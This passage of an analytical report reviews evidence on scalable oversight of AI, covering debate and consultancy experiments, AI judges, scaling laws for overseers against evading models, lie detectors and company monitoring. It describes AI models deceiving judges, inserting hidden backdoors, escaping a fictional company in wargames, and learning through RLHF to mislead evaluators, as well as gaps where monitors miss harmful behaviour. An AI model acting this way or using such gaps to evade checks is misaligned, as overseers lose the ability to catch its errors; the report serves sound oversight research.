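The 47 questions are a small sample. If the advantage of debate varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, this variation alone would give the average a standard error of 20 / √47 = 2.9 points. A 10-point advantage would then have a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 points, which excludes zero but doesn't account for differences between judges. Khan and colleagues' result is therefore the stronger evidence that debate beats consultancy when judges can't read the source. The 28-point gain over no help is weaker evidence about debate itself, since much of it may come from seeing quotations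 from a story that judges otherwise knew nothing about.

### How often the consultant lies

The advantage over consultancy also depends on a number that the researchers chose. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were right about 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer. With half the consultants honest, the overall 74% implies about 88% when the consultant was right. If consultants argued for the right answer in a share *q* of cases, accuracy would be

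88*q* + 60(1 − *q*).

This reaches debate's 84% when *q* is about 0.86. If the consultant were right more often than that, judges would do better with it than with debate. The crossover would probably come at a lower *q*, because judges would learn to trust a more reliable adviser. The share of wrong consultants is therefore an effect modifier, like the share of items that an AI assistant gets wrong.

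Michael and colleagues chose an even split as a worst case in which nobody can trust the expert. That is a sensible test for oversight of a deceptive AI, but the result does not show that debate beats an ordinary assistant, which usually tries to give the right answer. In the same experiment, GPT-4 was bad at deception, and judges did about equally well with AI debate (78%) and AI consultancy (80%).

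### Experiments with newer debaters

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people who may start with a wrong belief. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. They used Claude Opus 4.5 for both the debaters and the consultant. Each of the 507 participants chose a statement, went through a debate or another procedure, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants in each condition to hold a false general belief about the topic.

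Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and then answered the same question (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among those who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages correspond to groups of 92 and 80 people, respectively.

Each participant's own first answer is the baseline, so item difficulty and the person's knowledge cancel out of the before-and-after change. The starting points still matter, because the debate group began about 9 points below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group began slightly above it. If a debate only confused people into guessing again, the debate group would still rise about 9 points, more than half of its 16-point gain. No group answered twice without hearing arguments, so the experiment can't show how much people would have changed their answers anyway.

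Comparing the final answers avoids this problem if the groups were alike at the start. On that comparison, debate leads by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +24. Carro and colleagues describe random assignment to specific questions, but their main text doesn't explain how people were placed in the debate or consultancy group. It also gives a limit of 100 words per turn for debaters but doesn't give one for consultants. If both had the same limit, people who read debates saw twice as much AI-written text.

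Another group read a debate on one question, then answered a related one, and scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because this score is close to the main debate group's 57.6%. However, the interval for the difference is −15 to +13 points, so the data are also consistent with a much smaller benefit on related questions. Combining judges' answers by weighted vote raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but this is a reanalysis of answers from the main debate and discussion groups, not a separate confirmation.

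*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found higher accuracy with debate than with consultancy, in an experiment on claims about COVID-19. The judges held mainstream or sceptical views, and 448 completed tasks remained after a quality check. Confusing transcripts may lead to more careless-looking work, so it helps to compare how many tasks such a check removes from each condition. Consultancy was less accurate when the consultant disagreed with the judge's initial belief (58.7%) than when it agreed (62.8%). For judges with mainstream views the drop was larger, from 65.5% to 52.6%. The benefit of debate over consultancy therefore depends on what the judges already believe as well as on the items.

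### Using AI models as judges

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by replacing human judges with AI models. They can give each question to a fresh copy of the model in every condition, so question difficulty cancels out as in a crossover, but without memory or practice effects. They also don't lose judges who refuse to work unassisted. If the model's answers vary between runs, repeating each judgement reduces the randomness.

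*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares debate, consultancy and direct answering on tasks involving reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images. Weaker models judged arguments from stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat direct answering when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

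AI judges also make it easy to add conditions that separate possible causes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) included "double consultancy", in which the judge sees arguments for both answers from advisers who don't respond to each other.

| Judge accuracy | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
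| Hard questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. Hearing both sides accounts for nearly all of that advantage on easy questions and a little over half on hard ones, where the exchange between debaters may explain the rest. An experiment that compared debate only with a single consultant could not have separated these two effects.

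None of this shows how people would judge. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debate beat consultancy by 22 points for AI judges but only 10 for people, though the two kinds of judge appear to have worked on different questions. Carro and colleagues found that even the direction of the effect varied between models. When the models weren't told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while the smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 also began more than 30 points above the human groups, so questions that were hard for people were easy for it. Using fresh copies of a model makes the comparison fair for that model, but researchers still need a human experiment to learn whether the assistance helps people.

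### The audit answers side by side

"Not stated" in the table marks details missing from the published description.

| Study | Assignment | Same items in both conditions? | Selection of items | Time, information and practice | Dropped | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | One contractor per summary and condition; method not stated | Yes | Long passages, to enlarge the effect; some planted flaws | No time limit; similar time per critique | Comparison task, after a result within the noise | Unassisted contractors |
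| McAleese and colleagues | Method not stated | Yes, in the side-by-side ratings; apparently not for "flawless" answers | Bugs that people had caught, or had planted and checked against an AI | Time by condition not stated | 4% of tasks declined | Unassisted contractors; AI alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Workers alternated in random, counterbalanced order | Yes | Tempting wrong answers | Equal time limit; practice balanced | About 6% of workers, after attention checks | Story alone; story with quotations |
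| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Judges worked in both conditions; allocation of questions not stated | Not stated | Questions and arguments from the one-turn study | Equal time limit; payments changed between rounds | Weaker half of pilot judges; abstentions | Story with quotations |
| Michael and colleagues | Sides random; no random assignment to format described | Not by design | Hard for hurried readers; long context needed | Equal limits per round; consultancy started months later | Questions needing little context | Consultant, wrong half the time |
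| Khan and colleagues | Answer position and assignment random | Shared set of 47 test questions | Hard for hurried readers; clear to careful ones | Equal transcript length; no feedback during test | 9 of 30 judges, without using correct answers | Consultant; no help |
| Carro and colleagues | Questions random within topics; method for conditions not stated in main text | Yes, before and after a debate | Unfamiliar technologies | Consultants' word limit not stated in main text | Not stated in main text | Own first answer; consultant |

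## Deciding what a result supports about more capable AI

An experiment can do well on all six audit questions and still support only a narrow claim: assistance helped these reviewers, on these items, with this AI. Anyone who concludes that the method "will scale" is making further assumptions:

- Extending the result to other items of the same kind assumes that the study's items represent them.
- Extending it to harder items assumes that the effect does not shrink or reverse as difficulty rises.
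- Extending it to a stronger AI assumes that reviewers can spot its errors about as well as a weaker model's, and that the assistant doesn't share its blind spots.
- Extending it to an AI trained on reviewers' judgements assumes that the training doesn't favour mistakes that reviewers miss.

### Items that nobody can check

Researchers can score a judgement only if they know the right answer. So even in sandwiching studies, they leave out the questions that experts can't settle, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for.

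In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. If a team can't evaluate performance on such a task, it can't directly measure whether a method that works on other tasks also works on it.

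Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes: tasks that specialists can judge easily but other people can't, and research projects completed after the AI's training data ends. Both should be closer to the real problem than exam questions. But in both cases somebody eventually found the answer, so the items are still a selected set.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) tries to get more out of experts by letting them rule answers out. A heart specialist who can't name a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart disease. Suppose each question has four options, and the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong ones. An AI that answers wrongly will then pick the ruled-out option a third of the time, so

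AI accuracy = 1 − 3 × (share of items on which the AI picked the ruled-out option).

If that share is 10%, the AI's accuracy is 70%. Estimating accuracy to the same precision takes about four times as many labels with this method as with full answers. The method can score the AI on questions that no single expert can answer, but it requires a list of options and specialists who are right about the ones they rule out.

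Labels also become less useful as the AI improves, because some of them are wrong. Suppose 3% of the labels on a set of two-option questions are wrong, regardless of whether the AI is right. If the AI gets 20% of the questions wrong, about 11% of its apparent errors are correct answers with wrong labels. If it gets only 3% wrong, half are. A reviewer who accepts one of these correct answers is scored as having missed an error.

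### How a positive average can hide a decline

In a hypothetical example, reviewers face 1,000 AI outputs, and experts can label most of the easy ones but few of the hardest.

| Difficulty for reviewers | Outputs | With trusted labels | Effect of assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 190 | +4 points |
| Moderate | 300 | 240 | +12 points |
| Hard | 300 | 120 | 0 points |
| Hardest | 200 | 20 | −10 points |

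A study of the 570 labelled outputs finds that assistance raises accuracy by an average of 6.0 points. On the 430 outputs that nobody could label, assistance lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, so the average gain across all 1,000 is 2.4 points. The study's result is correct for the outputs it tested but has the wrong sign for the unlabelled ones, where reviewers most need help.

Reporting the effect at each level of difficulty would show the decline, but imprecisely. If the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across items, the average over the 20 hardest items has a standard error of 4.5 points from this variation alone. The labelled items at each level may also be easier than the unlabelled ones. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about hard items should therefore label more of them than a random sample would include, then reweight the results to match the intended mix.

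### The gap between the reviewer and the AI

The same items pose a different oversight problem when the AI is stronger, so a study should report not only how difficult its items are but also the gap between the AI's accuracy and that of unassisted reviewers on them.

The reviewer in the earlier example knows 40% of the answers, scores 55% without the AI, and defers to it on the questions they don't know. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be right whether or not the reviewer knows the answer.

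| AI alone | Gap between AI and reviewer | Reviewer with AI | Uplift | Advantage over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 points | 76% | +21 points | +16 points |
| 80% | 25 points | 88% | +33 points | +8 points |
| 95% | 40 points | 97% | +42 points | +2 points |

Uplift doubles as the AI improves, even though the reviewer never finds an error by examining the AI's answer. Rising uplift is therefore poor evidence that oversight will keep working as AI becomes more capable, unless reviewers also keep outperforming the AI alone.

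Published experiments show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, covers 370 results published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each as Hedges' *g*, a difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

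The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where the AI did, the combination beat people alone by 0.74 but fell short of the AI by 0.54. Where people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the better one. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments on different tasks, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with 73% accuracy. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting its every answer. In classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

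If that explanation is right, it is discouraging for scalable oversight, which concerns cases where the AI outperforms people. But the meta-analysis can't establish it, because nobody randomly assigned tasks to the studies. The experiments differed in their participants (doctors, students or online workers), AI systems, outcome measures and number of items, which ranged from 15 to 500 in the examples that Vaccaro and colleagues give. Any of these differences, or the difficulty of the items, could be correlated with the gap between people and AI.

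The same problem affects the comparison between types of task. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks where people chose between options (*g* = −0.27) and somewhat better on tasks where they created something (*g* = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). This difference may not come from the type of task, because researchers often score choices by accuracy and creative work by ratings, and they probably recruited different people for each. So although checking an AI's answer is usually a choice between options, the −0.27 may not apply to oversight. The same gain also produces a smaller *g* when participants' scores vary more. A 5-point gain is a *g* of 0.5 if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 0.25 if it is 20.

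The average shortfall of human-AI teams against the better of the person or the AI alone also seems to have changed over time. Recchia and colleagues point out that it was no longer clear among studies from 2022 and 2023. To learn whether the type of task matters, researchers would have to give the same people both types of task while holding the performance gap between people and AI constant.

### Will present gains fade?

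Recchia and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will gain less of an advantage from knowing things the model doesn't. The deferring reviewer's advantage does shrink, from 16 points to 2. That calculation assumes that the reviewer is as likely to know the answer when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If AI systems learn common knowledge first, their remaining errors will mostly concern things that reviewers don't know either, and the advantage will be even smaller than calculated.

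The argument applies to methods that depend on what reviewers already know, but it is weaker against methods that help them find things out, for example by pointing to a passage they can check. Debate is supposed to improve along with the AI, because a stronger debater should be better at exposing an opponent's mistake. Some researchers test whether it does by measuring how oversight changes with the strength of the models.

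### Extrapolating from weaker models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer, the "Guard", and an AI that tries to evade it, the "Houdini". They had AI models play both roles against one another and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400)).

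A Guard has an even chance against a Houdini with the same rating, and wins 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They expect a model's rating in the game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and flatten again once further ability no longer helps. From the slopes for both roles, they can predict how a Guard would do against a Houdini stronger than any in the data.

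"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measured how performance changes with general ability in four games between an overseer and an AI trying to defeat it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, an AI judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, an attacker hides a malicious function in a program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company. The effect of general ability differed considerably. Stronger models were better judges of debates but no better at winning them, which favours the overseer. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the defender.

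Engels and colleagues also ask whether a chain of overseers could oversee a much more capable model, with each overseer checking a slightly stronger model that then becomes the next overseer. Suppose a Guard has a 300-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and ratings in both roles rise point for point with general ability. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, the Guard is 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. If a model halfway between them is added, each Guard is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so both succeed in 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of cases. With four steps, the chance falls to 33% because there are more steps that can fail.

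Using the measured slopes and the best number of steps, they estimate these success rates for a 400-point gap in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites debate's rate as the highest of the four, but the comparison is misleading. Engels and colleagues note that a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Debate's 51.7% is therefore less than 2 points above guessing, while random players almost never win the other games.

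The Backdoor Code ratings also combine two kinds of Guard win, those where the Guard spots the backdoor and those where the Houdini fails to write one that works. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection. The steep rise in Houdini ratings with model capability therefore reflects better programming rather than better concealment, and it may not continue once nearly all the backdoors work.

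Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps fail independently. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so a flaw that one overseer misses may also get past the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or partly cancel. They also tested no human overseers. A person's ability does not rise with each generation of models, so the slopes for AI Guards do not apply to people.

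Even when a trend is straight, predictions far beyond the data are imprecise. Suppose assistance adds 12, 8 and 4 points when the AI is ahead of reviewers by 10, 20 and 30 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. Extending the line to a gap of 60 points predicts a loss of 8 points, with a 95% interval from −19 to +3. That interval assumes that the line stays straight, which the three measurements can't establish.

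### Trends that point in different directions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 AI models check one another's solutions to problems with known answers. To compare models fairly, they measured error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger models made fewer obvious slips, such as contradicting themselves, and more of their errors followed consistently from an early mistake. Wrong answer keys could also explain some of the drop, because they would account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors.

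Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on whether checkers caught wrong solutions, though checkers were more likely to reject correct solutions to harder problems. This is a good reason to report difficulty and AI strength separately, because a study that varied only problem difficulty would have missed the fall in error detection with stronger AI.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found a more encouraging trend using a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity and sends suspicious answers to trusted reviewers. With the detector set to flag 99% of deceptive answers, undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. But they had trained the detector on the same kind of data they used it on. When they trained it on other datasets and set it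 to flag 90% of deceptive answers, the share of honest answers it flagged rose from 0.3% to between 3.7% and 14% for a Llama model, and from 1.9% to at least 43% for a Qwen model. At that rate, reviewers would spend most of their time on honest answers.

A method that works on small models can also fail on more capable ones for reasons nobody has identified. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes ways of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. On small models, the best method recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the highest performance the strong model could achieve. The same method brought no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one method on Sonnet 4 and scored it in a simple way.

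Research on how AI models learn suggests that short extrapolations are safer than long ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training on easy questions gives 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones, but the benefit may decline when the difference in difficulty is large. Kordi and colleagues found that training carried over best to the neighbouring level of difficulty and sometimes made models worse when the difference was larger. Neither study involved human reviewers, whose abilities may carry over differently.

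These results don't rule out extrapolation, but they mean a trend needs testing before anyone relies on it. Researchers can fit the trend to weaker models and easier items, publish a forecast for a stronger model or a harder set of items, and then run the experiment. A few correct forecasts would be much better evidence for the trend than a good fit to the data used to estimate it.

### Errors that get past the checkers

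Extrapolation also assumes that future errors will resemble present ones apart from being harder to find. Training may make this assumption false, because developers use reviewers' judgements to correct the AI.

Suppose an AI makes 50 visible errors, of which reviewers catch 80%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%, so they catch half overall. If training then removes the errors they caught, 10 visible and 40 subtle ones remain, and the same reviewers would catch only 32% of errors in this new mix. An assistant that adds 15 points on visible errors and nothing on subtle ones would have raised overall detection by 7.5 points before the training but by only 3 points afterwards. Both figures fall because a larger share of the errors is subtle, even though the reviewers and the assistant are no worse than before and the AI has not tried to deceive anyone.

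Bowkis and colleagues expect this process to concentrate errors in AI-generated research where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found something similar in an experiment with earlier models, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. After this training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were not necessarily correct more often. Evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming.

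A fixed set of items can't reveal this problem. To measure it, researchers would have to train an AI on the judgements of assisted reviewers and then test new reviewers, with and without the assistant, on the errors the trained AI still makes.

### What AI companies use in practice

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that no leading AI company had been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether that is true depends on what counts as such a protocol.

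*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer checks every code change proposed within OpenAI. The reviewer builds partly on lessons from CriticGPT, which was not suitable for everyday use. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) presented it as "scalable oversight in practice". If AI-written critiques count as scalable oversight, the reviewer is a documented case of scalable oversight in everyday use.

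The published evidence shows that engineers use the reviewer, but not how much it improves their judgement. They change their code after 52.7% of its comments, either because the comment is right or perhaps because complying is easier than arguing. OpenAI has also seen fewer changes that need later bug fixes, but it reports no comparison group. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test of how many problems the reviewer could find included only problems that people had already identified. Trębacz said that even experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct, so trusted labels are scarce here too. The reviewer and the AI that writes much of the code also share an underlying model, which could give them the same blind spots.

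Bodkin and colleagues' observation seems to hold for debate and for recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on human judgements help people supervise further systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026), a survey, concludes that there is too little evidence to rank such methods for AI agents in production. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026) describes AI monitors checking the work of AI agents, while people look at a small selection. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after AI filters and summarizes them further. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that this is at most 0.0001% of the agents' activity. Companies choose what to disclose, so they may be using methods they haven't described.

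If an experiment found that an assistant helped people judge those 50 transcripts, the result would apply only to cases the monitors had flagged. Harmful behaviour the monitors missed would never reach a reviewer. A company could check for it by also giving reviewers a random sample of unflagged transcripts, though finding rare problems would require a large sample.

### A ladder of claims

Each claim in the table goes further than the one above it.

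| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Assistance helped on this set of items | Random assignment, comparable items in both conditions, and an account of every missing judgement |
| It helps on work of this kind | A random sample of that work, with enough items to generalise from |
| It helps people to catch AI errors, beyond what they already know | Better results than the AI alone, and better results than unassisted reviewers on AI errors whose answers the reviewers did not know |
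| It helps on harder items | The effect at each level of difficulty, and a correct forecast for a harder set |
| It helps with stronger AI | The same items judged with several AI models, and a correct forecast for a newer one |
| It helps against errors that have escaped earlier checks | Tests against an AI trained or instructed to get errors past assisted reviewers |
| It gives reliable oversight of stronger systems | All of the above, plus a low rate of missed errors in the whole process as the company runs it |

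Evidence for a claim lower in the table does not make up for missing evidence for a claim above it. For example, Engels and colleagues address stronger AI, but they use AI overseers, so their results can't show that a method helps people, even on today's items.

Unlike the others, the last claim is about how many errors get through, not how much assistance helps. An assistant that raises error detection from 50% to 70% helps a lot, but 30% of errors still get through. A comparison with existing human oversight can't show that few enough errors get through unless someone has measured how good that oversight is. In part of a safety argument, Google DeepMind assumed that oversight of its internal AI systems would be at least as strong as oversight of its employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the human baseline was "asserted,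 not demonstrated".

When nobody can label the real outputs as right or wrong, a company can estimate how often reviewers miss errors by planting some or waiting for real ones to come to light. Showing that this miss rate is low takes many errors. If reviewers caught all 300 independent errors in a test, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate would be about 1%, and that limit would apply only to errors like the ones in the test.
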